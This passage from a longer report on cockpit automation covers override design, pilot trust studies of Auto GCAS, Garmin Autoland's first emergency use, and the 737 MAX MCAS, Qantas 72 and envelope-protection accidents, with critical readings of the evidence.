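The off switch has the longest-lasting effect, so its indication should be the clearest. Pilots still need it for a system that keeps misbehaving. An easy override probably makes them less likely to switch the system off, since they can reject one needless takeover and stay protected against the next. The guidance also specifies that the autopilot's disconnect button should be on the control wheel, within reach of a finger or thumb, and easy to find without looking. Pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable substitute.

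### When the pilot is the backup

Override and disconnect buttons help only if the pilot can then take over the task. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by whether the design relies on the pilot being able to do so. It applies the categories to individual tasks, such as controlling speed, rather than whole aircraft.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
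|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

With supervised automation, the pilot must notice when something goes wrong and correct it or take over. Alternative automation can work unwatched, but the pilot must do the task in conditions the automation cannot handle. Autonomous automation has no human backup for its task, so it must respond properly in every possible condition.

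Under this framework, a designer who relies on the pilot to take over must define the pilot's role and make sure that a qualified pilot can perform it. The pilot must also be able to predict the system's behaviour early enough to intervene. The FAA lists reasons why this may not always work. Pilots may rely on the automation too much, and those who seldom fly by hand may lose the skill to do so. Automation that reduces the workload in normal flight can increase it when something fails. The agency adds that traditional methods of assessing failures do not account for the range of pilot behaviour.

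That last weakness can badly distort a safety calculation. Suppose an autopilot disconnects in difficult conditions once in 10,000 flight hours. If pilots fail to recover from one in 1,000 of these disconnections, there is one accident in 10 million hours. If they fail to recover from one in 10, there is one in 100,000 hours. The autopilot is equally reliable in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes from the assumption about pilots.

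The framework is a set of principles and terms to guide later requirements, but emergency systems fit its categories awkwardly. While the pilot is awake, Auto GCAS resembles alternative automation, because it can avoid the ground unsupervised and so can the pilot. Once the pilot has blacked out, which is the emergency the designers built the system for, it still does nothing if its data fail, and nobody can step in.

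### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland has the same difficulty on a longer timescale. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself, sometimes after gentler steps have failed. AOPA, the US pilots' association, describes one such sequence in *Hands off*. The system first nudges the controls to keep the aircraft within its limits. If the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, it levels the aircraft, and if the pilot does not switch that off after a while, Autoland begins. Each step gives a pilot who is able to fly a chance to respond before the system takes more control.

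Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The automatic systems engaged, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there and landed it safely.

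The pilots could have taken over from Autoland. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that neither was incapacitated and that both were prepared to fly by hand if the system malfunctioned. They left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that a pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or a button on the autopilot panel. After a loss of pressure, the aircraft first makes an automatic emergency descent, normally to 15,000 feet, and Autoland starts only if nobody has cancelled the descent.

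The account of the pilots' condition comes from their employer, which has an interest in defending their decision. But another pilot in the area told AIN that he had heard somebody report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, so at least one of the two was conscious and able to talk for part of the flight.

The operator also called the emergency systems "binary (all-or-nothing)". Whoever cancels Autoland must take over every task, including navigation and the approach. That made taking over less attractive to a crew in cloud and ice with an unexplained failure. The pilots still had to monitor Autoland because it has serious gaps. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that it cannot detect other aircraft, does not follow collision-avoidance instructions, and will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. An alert pilot can cover those gaps by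 cancelling Autoland, but a passenger whose pilot has collapsed can't.

The transition left air traffic control badly informed. As the King Air approached, Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation", a fixed phrase it uses however it was started. When someone on board presses the button to talk, the system transmits on the emergency frequency, which may be why the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The British notice tells controllers to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active. That is sensible, but the controller in Colorado, who was clearing the runway, had no way of knowing that the two pilots could fly. If Autoland had broadcast only that the automatic system was in control, the message would have been accurate, and the crew could have added the rest.

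## What pilots said and did about trusting these systems

The King Air crew left Autoland in control, but it is hard to tell from one emergency why pilots trust a machine that can take over. Researchers have questioned Auto GCAS pilots directly, starting with test pilots who flew the system before it entered service. The pilots gave several reasons for trusting it, only some of which concern its limits or the handover of control.

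### Fifteen test pilots

Lyons and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account of the same project. The pilots were 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto GCAS at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years.

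Each pilot filled in an online questionnaire about their first impressions of the system, their experience with it and their reasons for trusting or distrusting it. The researchers then interviewed each pilot for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. They also watched test missions and spent time with pilots at conferences and meals, partly to win the confidence of a small, close-knit profession.

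Four reasons for trust stood out:

| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms | Limits: the system may act only when a crash is very close |
| Proven reliability | Neither limits nor handover |
| The chevrons on the head-up display | Handover: they show a takeover approaching |
| A familiar manoeuvre | Partly limits: the system has only one action, and pilots already know it |

False alarms mattered most to pilots. Lyons and colleagues write that these pilots strongly objected to interference from a machine, and accepted the system much more readily once they stopped worrying about it. Koltai and colleagues quantify this concern as a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds. In interviews, pilots said that Auto GCAS did not act sooner than they would have.

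The manoeuvre's familiarity is harder to classify, because a system that could perform only one strange manoeuvre would have just as small a decision space, but pilots would probably like it less.

None of the four reasons concerns how the system gives control back. The pilots may have had no complaints about how it did this, since it leaves them in a wings-level climb. Even so, the interviews support only the part of the claim about predictable handover that concerns taking control.

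Some pilots trusted Auto GCAS before they had flown it, because they thought well of the people who built it. Most of the pilots strongly agreed with positive statements about their working relationships with the engineers and managers. A squadron pilot who has never met the engineers would not have this reason to trust Auto GCAS. The pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot, rather than a manager or an engineer, presented it to them.

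Reputation could also work against the system. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed was carrying it. Some pilots based their opinions of Auto GCAS, good or bad, on a different system that they had flown and mistaken for it.

### How well the pilots' trust fitted the system

Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph, once for when they first met the system and once for the present. The horizontal axis showed how capable they thought the system was, and the vertical axis showed how much they trusted it. A diagonal line marked the points where the two matched. Eleven pilots completed the graph. They tended to start below the line, trusting the system less than they thought it deserved, and to move up towards it with experience, but they finished slightly below it.

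The researchers interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn in training. But the pilots supplied both values, so the graph shows only that their trust roughly matched their own opinion of the system. A pilot who wrongly believed that Auto GCAS could avoid other aircraft, and trusted it to do so, could have put a mark exactly on the line. To find out whether the pilots' trust matched the system's real abilities, the researchers could have described a series of dives and asked the pilots in which ones Auto GCAS would step in.

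The pilots were also willing to give the machine a lot of authority. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, 64 percent said they would be comfortable with level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels. Koltai and colleagues conclude that good experience with a system makes people more willing to accept its authority. That is plausible, but pilots who liked the system may also have chosen to work on it for longer.

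### The engineers' account

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) asked 15 of the engineers similar questions and interviewed 12 of them for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Thirteen of the 15 were flight-test engineers. Four in five chose level 7, and they also finished slightly below the diagonal on the trust graph. They said their first impression of Auto GCAS had little effect on their final trust, which followed the test data.

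The researchers also asked the engineers which level they thought pilots would choose. Level 7 was again the most common answer, but only 46 percent gave it. Niedober and colleagues treat this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots well. It could equally show that many engineers misjudged how much authority the pilots would accept.

One engineer needed two points to place the pilots' trust on the graph, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A pilot who is certain that Auto GCAS would save him may still switch it off if he expects it to spoil his attack run, and a single trust score would not show why.

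The engineers' work also explains why the pilots' dislike of interference led to a machine with more authority. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, so a warning has to sound at least two seconds before the last moment for a recovery. But pilots regard a recovery as premature if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before that moment. Any warning early enough to be useful would therefore come at least half a second too early for them. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible, and that the designers had to automate the recovery to remove the pilot's reaction time.

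The argument depends on pilots judging a warning by the same standard as a recovery. They may not, because a sound half a second early is much less intrusive than a 5 g pull-up. The chevrons also appear before the takeover, and many pilots liked them. The argument is strongest for a warning that requires an immediate response, since an alert pilot would repeatedly have to respond during dives that were under control.

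### Pilots in operational squadrons

The test pilots and engineers had helped to develop Auto GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased them in its favour. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) provides a check on this. It reports an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, conducted after the system had entered service. The factors related to trust concerned the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system, or the situation, which agreed with earlier research on trust in automation.

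Only about 12 percent of the pilots, roughly 17 people, said they had experienced an activation. The other 125 or so were judging a takeover they had never been through, so their trust must have come from other sources, such as training, the chevrons, other pilots' stories and long periods in which the system didn't intervene. This is unavoidable with a system that activates so rarely, but it makes squadron pilots very different from the test pilots, who had seen the system work repeatedly.

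*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) covers 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, apparently the same ones. It applies the technology acceptance model, the theory that people use a technology if they find it useful, and find it useful partly because it is easy to use. Among these pilots, perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of the system, and ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness.

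The survey relied on pilots' own reports of how much they used Auto GCAS, not on records of the switch. A pilot who left the system on for 95 flights out of 100, but turned it off for the five lowest and most dangerous, could honestly report that he nearly always used it, even though he went without its protection when he was most likely to need it. Records of when pilots switched the system off, and what they were doing at the time, would be much better evidence.

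### Why the interviews cannot single out limits or handover

The Auto GCAS that the test pilots flew had narrow limits and took over in a predictable way. It was also highly reliable, used a manoeuvre they already knew and came from engineers they respected. Because all of these were present for every pilot, we cannot tell how much of the pilots' trust came from the narrow limits and predictable takeovers. Koltai and colleagues say that their data cannot establish causes.

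A fair test would keep reliability constant and change only the range of actions the system can choose from. For example, researchers could build two simulated systems that prevented the same share of crashes and gave the same number of false alarms. One would always pull straight up, while the other would choose among three escape manoeuvres. If pilots trusted the first system more, the narrower limits would probably be the reason. None of the Auto GCAS studies made such a comparison.

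The pilots' explanations are some evidence of what shaped their trust, especially since they agreed on false alarms. But people sometimes misjudge what shapes their opinions. The air traffic controllers in Westin's main experiment sometimes rejected their own solutions without recognising them. A pilot might similarly credit the chevrons for trust that came mainly from hundreds of uneventful flights.

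### An automated pilot with more to decide

An experiment at Georgia Tech came closer to changing the decision space. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had people act as intelligence analysts in a simulated aircraft cabin. An automated pilot flew along a coast while the analyst identified ships. Some ships were armed, and the aircraft took damage if it flew inside the ring around one.

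The researchers compared two versions of the automated pilot. The waypoint version followed a planned search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it around the armed ships by clicking on the map. The other version had a wider decision space because it could change course to avoid the rings, using control barrier functions. Each participant worked with both versions, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones.

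A companion paper, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, reports that the analysis covered 27 people, of whom 22 had no flying experience and only one held a pilot's licence. This sample is reasonable for a study of future crews without pilots, but it is weak evidence of how fighter pilots would react.

With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage under either version. With many, the threat-avoiding pilot reduced the damage, although missions took longer. The researchers combined damage and time into a score from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart the middle half of the scores were:

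| | Waypoint version | Threat-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, few ships | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Spread of scores, many ships | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed a question on the situation, many ships | 70.3% | 44.4% |

Agbeyibor and colleagues take the narrow spread as a sign that the threat-avoiding pilot made results more predictable. That is true of a typical run, but the measure excludes the worst quarter of the scores, where a rare failure would appear. When the rings of several ships overlapped, the software sometimes could not find a safe command, and it kept flying into the danger without warning. At least five runs with many ships had unusually high damage for this reason, and the researchers left another five extreme scores off their plot.

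When the avoidance function failed, participants took damage if they did not notice in time and steer away. The researchers call this over-reliance. Some participants may well have stopped checking, but they were also busy with 20 moving ships, and the display did not show whether the avoidance function was working. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the control station just as much with the threat-avoiding pilot as with the waypoint version, so they may have been watching but had no good reason to suspect a failure.

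The fall in awareness from 70.3 to 44.4 percent is also less certain than it looks, because each run ended with a single question and the questions differed. In the researchers' examples for the runs with many ships, participants using the waypoint version had to say how many red ships had appeared, while those using the threat-avoiding version had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder.

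The study provides even less evidence on whether the wider decision space changed trust, because the researchers gave the trust questionnaire after the last run, when everybody had used every version, so there is no separate score for each. The interviews are more informative. Participants liked being able to leave the avoidance to the machine, but those who had seen it fail said they trusted it less afterwards. Most would have trusted the automated pilot with general navigation in real life, but not with precise flying close to enemy ships. This distinction is sensible, because the automated pilot had failed close to the ships.

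Two other versions of the automated pilot in the companion paper divided authority differently between person and machine. In one, participants had to request a change of course, and the machine could refuse without giving a reason, which caused the most frustration of any version. In the other, the machine suggested a new search pattern and waited for the participant to accept or reject it. When there were many ships, participants using this version had the best awareness of the situation, perhaps because they had to study the map before deciding. The same doubt about the questions applies here.

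Participants also complained that the aircraft did not turn at once when they clicked on a new destination. The aircraft needed room to turn, but the display drew a straight line to the destination. A curved line would have shown them what the aircraft was about to do without changing its authority. This supports the case for good cues, although the researchers did not test a display with a curved line. They found no significant relationship between trust and how well a mission went.

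### Changing the accuracy of the advice

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) kept the machine's authority the same and varied how often it was right. Their 28 participants sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed combat aircraft against enemy air defences. Half were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

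In each mission, participants decided whether each of five radar signals came from a real target or a decoy. The tablet showed a confidence score for each signal, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the readings from individual aircraft before deciding. Afterwards, they received a report on whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and the tablet prompted them if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

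As Scielzo and Lin describe them in their results, the missions differed like this:

| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Good |
| 2 | Good | Good |
| 3 | Good | Bad |
| 4 | Bad | Bad |

Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. This large difference came from accuracy rather than any change in what the machine could do. It supports the test pilots' view that proven reliability was one reason for their trust.

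Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy anchors trust, because trust in mission 3 stayed high even though the last two recommendations were bad. If so, a system's first few actions could have a lasting effect on whether pilots accept it. But mission 3 had three good recommendations and mission 1 had only two, so the number of good recommendations could explain the result as well as their order could. A better test would compare missions with the same number of good recommendations in different orders. The paper's design table also contradicts this account of mission 3, because it lists all five recommendations as inaccurate.

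Participants' reported trust did not always match their behaviour. Their trust ratings during the missions had no significant relationship with how often they followed the recommendations. Their answers to a questionnaire after each mission were more closely related to how often they did so, with a correlation of 0.48. That still leaves more than three quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so trust scores are a poor substitute for observing what pilots do.

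The experiment also casts some doubt on the Auto GCAS test pilots' belief that the younger "Nintendo" generation accepts automation more easily. Scielzo and Lin's pilots averaged 50 years old and their non-pilots about 33, yet the pilots scored higher on a general questionnaire about trusting technology. Flying experience may explain this, since the groups differed in experience as well as age. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a simulator company that funded the study, and one of their aims was to validate a trust measure from their own earlier research.

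### Whether protection makes pilots bolder

The Auto GCAS test pilots provided a little direct evidence that protection leads to bolder flying. Three of the 15 told Koltai and colleagues that having the system would change the way pilots fly. Two of the three had long experience with it and had been able to watch other pilots. One pilot said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because he had Auto GCAS.

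That is one pilot's recollection, without altitude data to support it. The three comments don't show how common the behaviour is, because other pilots may have noticed a change and not mentioned it. Still, at least one pilot in a small group of highly trained professionals flew differently, although the designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

Pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons would make this worse. Developmental test pilots, who check that a system works as designed, typically wanted them off by default. Operational test pilots, who check that it is useful on real missions, typically wanted them on. Supporters said the chevrons let a pilot recover before the machine has to, while opponents feared that pilots would use them to fly lower. Both sides assumed that pilots would adjust their flying to the chevrons, but they disagreed about which adjustment was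 more likely.

Koltai and colleagues suggest settling the question in a simulator by showing the chevrons to one group of pilots but not another and comparing how low they fly. This would isolate the effect of the chevrons, which the interviews could not do. However, crashing in a simulator is not dangerous, so pilots in both groups might fly lower than they would in a real aircraft.

F-16s did not keep hitting the ground after Auto GCAS arrived, which suggests that pilots have not cancelled out its protection by flying more boldly. The accident record cannot show whether they now fly lower, because the system may be saving them when they do.

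Some pilots may not think they need Auto GCAS themselves. Several test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it would be good for their fellow pilots, but did not mention that it might save them too. Nearly all of them knew somebody who had died in a CFIT accident. The researchers also learned that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes weed out weak pilots. A pilot who thinks only others need Auto GCAS has little reason to fly lower because of it, but also little reason to leave it on if it gets in the way.

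## When a machine's limits are hidden, wrong or too wide

Auto GCAS pilots knew what the system could do before it took over. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX knew much less about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when it sensed a high angle of attack. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor, and two crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. MCAS, like Auto GCAS, had essentially one manoeuvre, so limiting a machine to a few actions is not enough to make it safe.

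### The decision space of MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled near a stall. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, explains that certification rules did not let the pitch controls become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS served both purposes by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that trims the nose up or down. Pilots also control pitch with the control column, which moves the elevators at the back of the stabilizer.

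MCAS could act when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so a false reading changed the conditions in which it could act. At one point on the first accident flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read −3, a difference of 21. If the threshold were 12 degrees (an invented figure, since the real one varied with speed), MCAS would act on the left sensor's reading whenever the true angle was above −9 degrees. That range covers nearly all normal flying, including ordinary climbs, although MCAS was meant for rare manoeuvres.

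MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, during development, flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees and left it at about 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so a single command at low speed could now use about 60 percent of that range instead of 14 percent.

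The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command but not to the total. A pilot could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset it. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS could push again. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each push. If a pilot undid only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, eight pushes would leave 4 degrees of nose-down trim.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pulling still moved the elevators, but it no longer stopped the stabilizer from counteracting them.

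Pilots had little chance of learning any of this. In March 2016, the month it decided to expand MCAS, Boeing began proposing to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from earlier 737s. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failures, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the sensors should have been standard, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline in the first crash, had not chosen it.

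### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, engineers in Bali replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The new one was misaligned by about 21 degrees, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. When the aircraft took off from Jakarta on 29 October, the captain's stick shaker came on, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's.

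The table shows what MCAS and the crew did in turn, with times and trim readings from KNKT. On the trim scale, 0 is fully nose-down, 4 is neutral, and one unit is one degree of stabilizer movement.

| Time after first push | What MCAS did | What the crew did | Trim reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Trimmed nose-down for about 10 seconds as the flaps finished retracting | The captain pulled back, ordered the flaps out again and trimmed up for 5 seconds | Fell from 6.1 to 3.8, then rose to 4.7 |
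| 2:54 | Pushed for 2 seconds once the flaps were up again | The captain trimmed up for 6 seconds | 6.2 |
| 3:07 | Pushed for 6 seconds | The captain trimmed up for 8 seconds | Rose from 4.7 to 6.3 |
| 3:27 to 8:05 | Pushed 19 more times | The captain trimmed up after each push | Between 4.5 and 5.8 |
| 8:27 | Pushed for 8 seconds | The first officer, now flying, trimmed up for 1 second | Fell from 5.4 to 3.4, then rose to 3.5 |
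| 8:42 | Pushed for 3 seconds | The first officer trimmed up for 5 seconds in two attempts | Fell to 2.9, then rose to 3.4 |
| 8:54 | Pushed for 8 seconds | The first officer trimmed up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 9:10 | Pushed for 4 seconds | The first officer trimmed up for 2 seconds | 0.3 |

Early on, the crew stopped MCAS without knowing it. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes because it could not act with the flaps out. They then retracted the flaps, without any discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS began pushing the nose down again. A pilot who had read a description of MCAS might have left the flaps extended.

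The captain then countered 21 pushes in a little over five minutes. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than he could, which made this harder. According to KNKT, MCAS moved it 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. In the third exchange, the captain trimmed for eight seconds and recovered 1.6 units, or 0.2 units per second. At those rates, undoing a four-second push takes more than five seconds. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the unreliable airspeed checklist and answering air traffic control.

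The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The investigators' timeline doesn't show him explaining how much he had been trimming. Like the autopilot on the Boeing 747 near San Francisco in 1985, he had been masking a problem that whoever took over would have to handle. In the minute after the handover, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it back up for 10. He pulled on the column with increasing force, reaching 103 pounds, although the certification limit for a short two-handed pull is 75. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

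### Two other crews

Another crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same misaligned sensor, from Bali to Jakarta the night before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was "too heavy to hold back". The captain used two cutout switches beside the throttles to turn off electric power to the stabilizer. When he turned the power back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel.

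Boeing's existing procedure therefore worked, but that crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find it, after 12 activations and with a third pilot helping. The captain did not record the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log. He reported airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light about control feel, so the engineers in Jakarta looked for other faults.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines to use the cutout switches, and Boeing told them about MCAS. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* recounts that on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew taking off from Addis Ababa reported a "flight control problem" and crashed soon afterwards, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report found that the left sensor had suddenly read about 59 degrees higher than the right.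 The crew used the cutout switches, but only after MCAS had pushed the nose down. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the hand wheel hard to turn, and the first officer said manual trim was not working. Electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

This second crash is evidence that telling pilots about a machine's limits does not make up for limits that are too wide. Investigators disagree about how well the crew had been prepared, which weakens that evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board also complained that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. Even so, the crew found the remedy that had saved the aircraft in Indonesia and still could not regain control.

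### Why the extra authority raised no alarm

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake, and classed the failure as "major", meaning a significant reduction in safety margins or increase in workload. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. With the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to use a second sensor or do the more detailed failure analysis that the more severe categories require.

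The rating depended on pilots responding within three seconds and trimming the aircraft fully back. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled the column within two seconds of the first push but did not use the trim switches until about ten seconds after the push began. In simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the stick shaker and conflicting displays that a false sensor reading would cause. Test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed crews would trim fully back.

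During development in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020).

It is unclear how carefully Boeing tested the larger limit. According to one passage in KNKT's report, Boeing evaluated a full low-speed command in a simulator and rated it "minor", but according to another, no simulation went as far as 2.5 degrees. Boeing also failed to update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the increase, although Boeing had briefed the agency's flight-test staff.

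The sensor rarely failed. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations around takeoff, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million hours of flying on 737s, or roughly one per 10 million hours. Only failures of the sensor in use affect MCAS, so the relevant rate might be one per 20 million. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the count covers only failures around takeoff. A rate of one per 20 million hours would comfortably meet the requirement for a major failure and perhaps even a hazardous one, but it is about 50 times too high for a catastrophic one.

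KNKT calculates a worse rate, one failure per million hours, from the MAX's own short record, but the calculation is based on a single failure. On either estimate, whether one sensor was enough depended mainly on what Boeing expected pilots to do when it failed.

### How the redesign narrowed the limits

Boeing described the redesign in its statement on the Indonesian report. It changed three of the four parts of the decision space:

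| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it may act | One sensor reads high | Both sensors must agree |
| What it may do | Trim the nose down | The same |
| How much control power it has | Up to 2.5 degrees per push, with no limit on the total | Never more than the pilot can counter with the control column |
| When it must stop | After a push, but it can push again five seconds after the pilot trims | After one activation per event |

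The FAA made these changes mandatory in November 2020. If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the system now has to shut off for the rest of the flight. The difference was 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check alone would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight. As with the "do no harm" rule in Auto GCAS, the tradeoff is that the system will sometimes be off when it might have helped.

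The other two changes matter if the check fails, because two sensors can agree and still be wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. German investigators found that the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew got it under control. The crew later restored normal handling by switching off part of the air data system.

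The FAA also required new crew procedures and simulator training, so pilots now learn about MCAS, and the system itself is weaker. An improved safety record could not show how much each change contributed.

### Qantas 72: a published limit and false data

The Airbus A330's manuals and pilot training cover its flight protections, including one that lowers the nose if the angle of attack becomes too high. On 7 October 2008, this protection lowered the nose of Qantas flight 72, which was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth and was nowhere near a stall.

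The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause in its 2011 final report. Three units supplied angle-of-attack data to the flight-control computers, and one had begun sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. The computers could normally handle a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, they could accept it as genuine. They did so twice within three minutes.

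The first time, the computers commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft didn't seem to respond. The nose dropped to about 8 degrees below the horizon, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

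Under its published limit, the protection would act only at a high angle of attack. In practice, it acted when the computers calculated that the angle was high, and bad data could make that calculation wrong. The crew had no display to show when this happened, so knowing the rule could not have helped the captain predict the dive.

The ATSB knew of no other such failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and Airbus changed the software afterwards. The protection stopped pushing the nose down once the false value passed, whereas MCAS kept doing so repeatedly for as long as its sensor read high. That difference probably explains much of why everyone on the Qantas flight survived.

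### Limits that hold and limits that yield

The Qantas captain faced "hard" envelope protection. Envelope protection keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude, load or angle of attack, and pilots cannot exceed a hard limit whatever force they apply to the controls. Airbus has used hard limits since the A320. In normal operation, its computers limit the aircraft to about 2.5 g, 67 degrees of bank and a maximum angle of attack. Boeing's 777 and 787 have "soft" limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough.

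A hard limit is easiest to justify when a pilot suddenly sees a mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how far to pull, and a frightened pilot may pull too little or too much. But pilots may come to depend on a hard limit, and it can disappear, as it did on Air France 447.

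Soft limits make more sense when the designers have missed something. When a Boeing 747 dived near San Francisco in 1985, the recovery briefly put about 5 g on the aircraft, twice the 2.5 g limit on an Airbus. It landed with a badly damaged tail. At the same speed, a 2.5 g pull-out would have needed more than two and a half times the height. However, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

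An accident at Bilbao in February 2001 is also evidence for soft limits. An Iberia A320 met strong gusts just before landing, and both pilots pulled back to abandon the approach. The angle-of-attack protection lowered the nose anyway, and the aircraft hit the runway so hard that its nose gear collapsed. Nobody died, but the aircraft was beyond repair. The sensors were working correctly, but the protection followed a rule that did not suit an aircraft a few feet above the ground. Airbus later changed the rule.

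Accident statistics do not show which is better. Airbus reports a much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for jets with envelope protection than for the previous generation, but its figures group its own aircraft with the 777 and 787, so they only support having protection of some kind. A comparison of the two manufacturers' fleets would also reflect differences in routes, airlines, training and age.

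MCAS was not a hard limit, because pilots could override it with the trim switches or shut it off completely. But it was not clearly a soft limit either. A soft limit is useful only if the pilot has enough strength and time to overcome it, and the Lion Air first officer ran out of both. The redesign gives the control column enough power to counter MCAS, which is closer to what Boeing's soft limits are supposed to offer.

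### Were these really failures of decision space?

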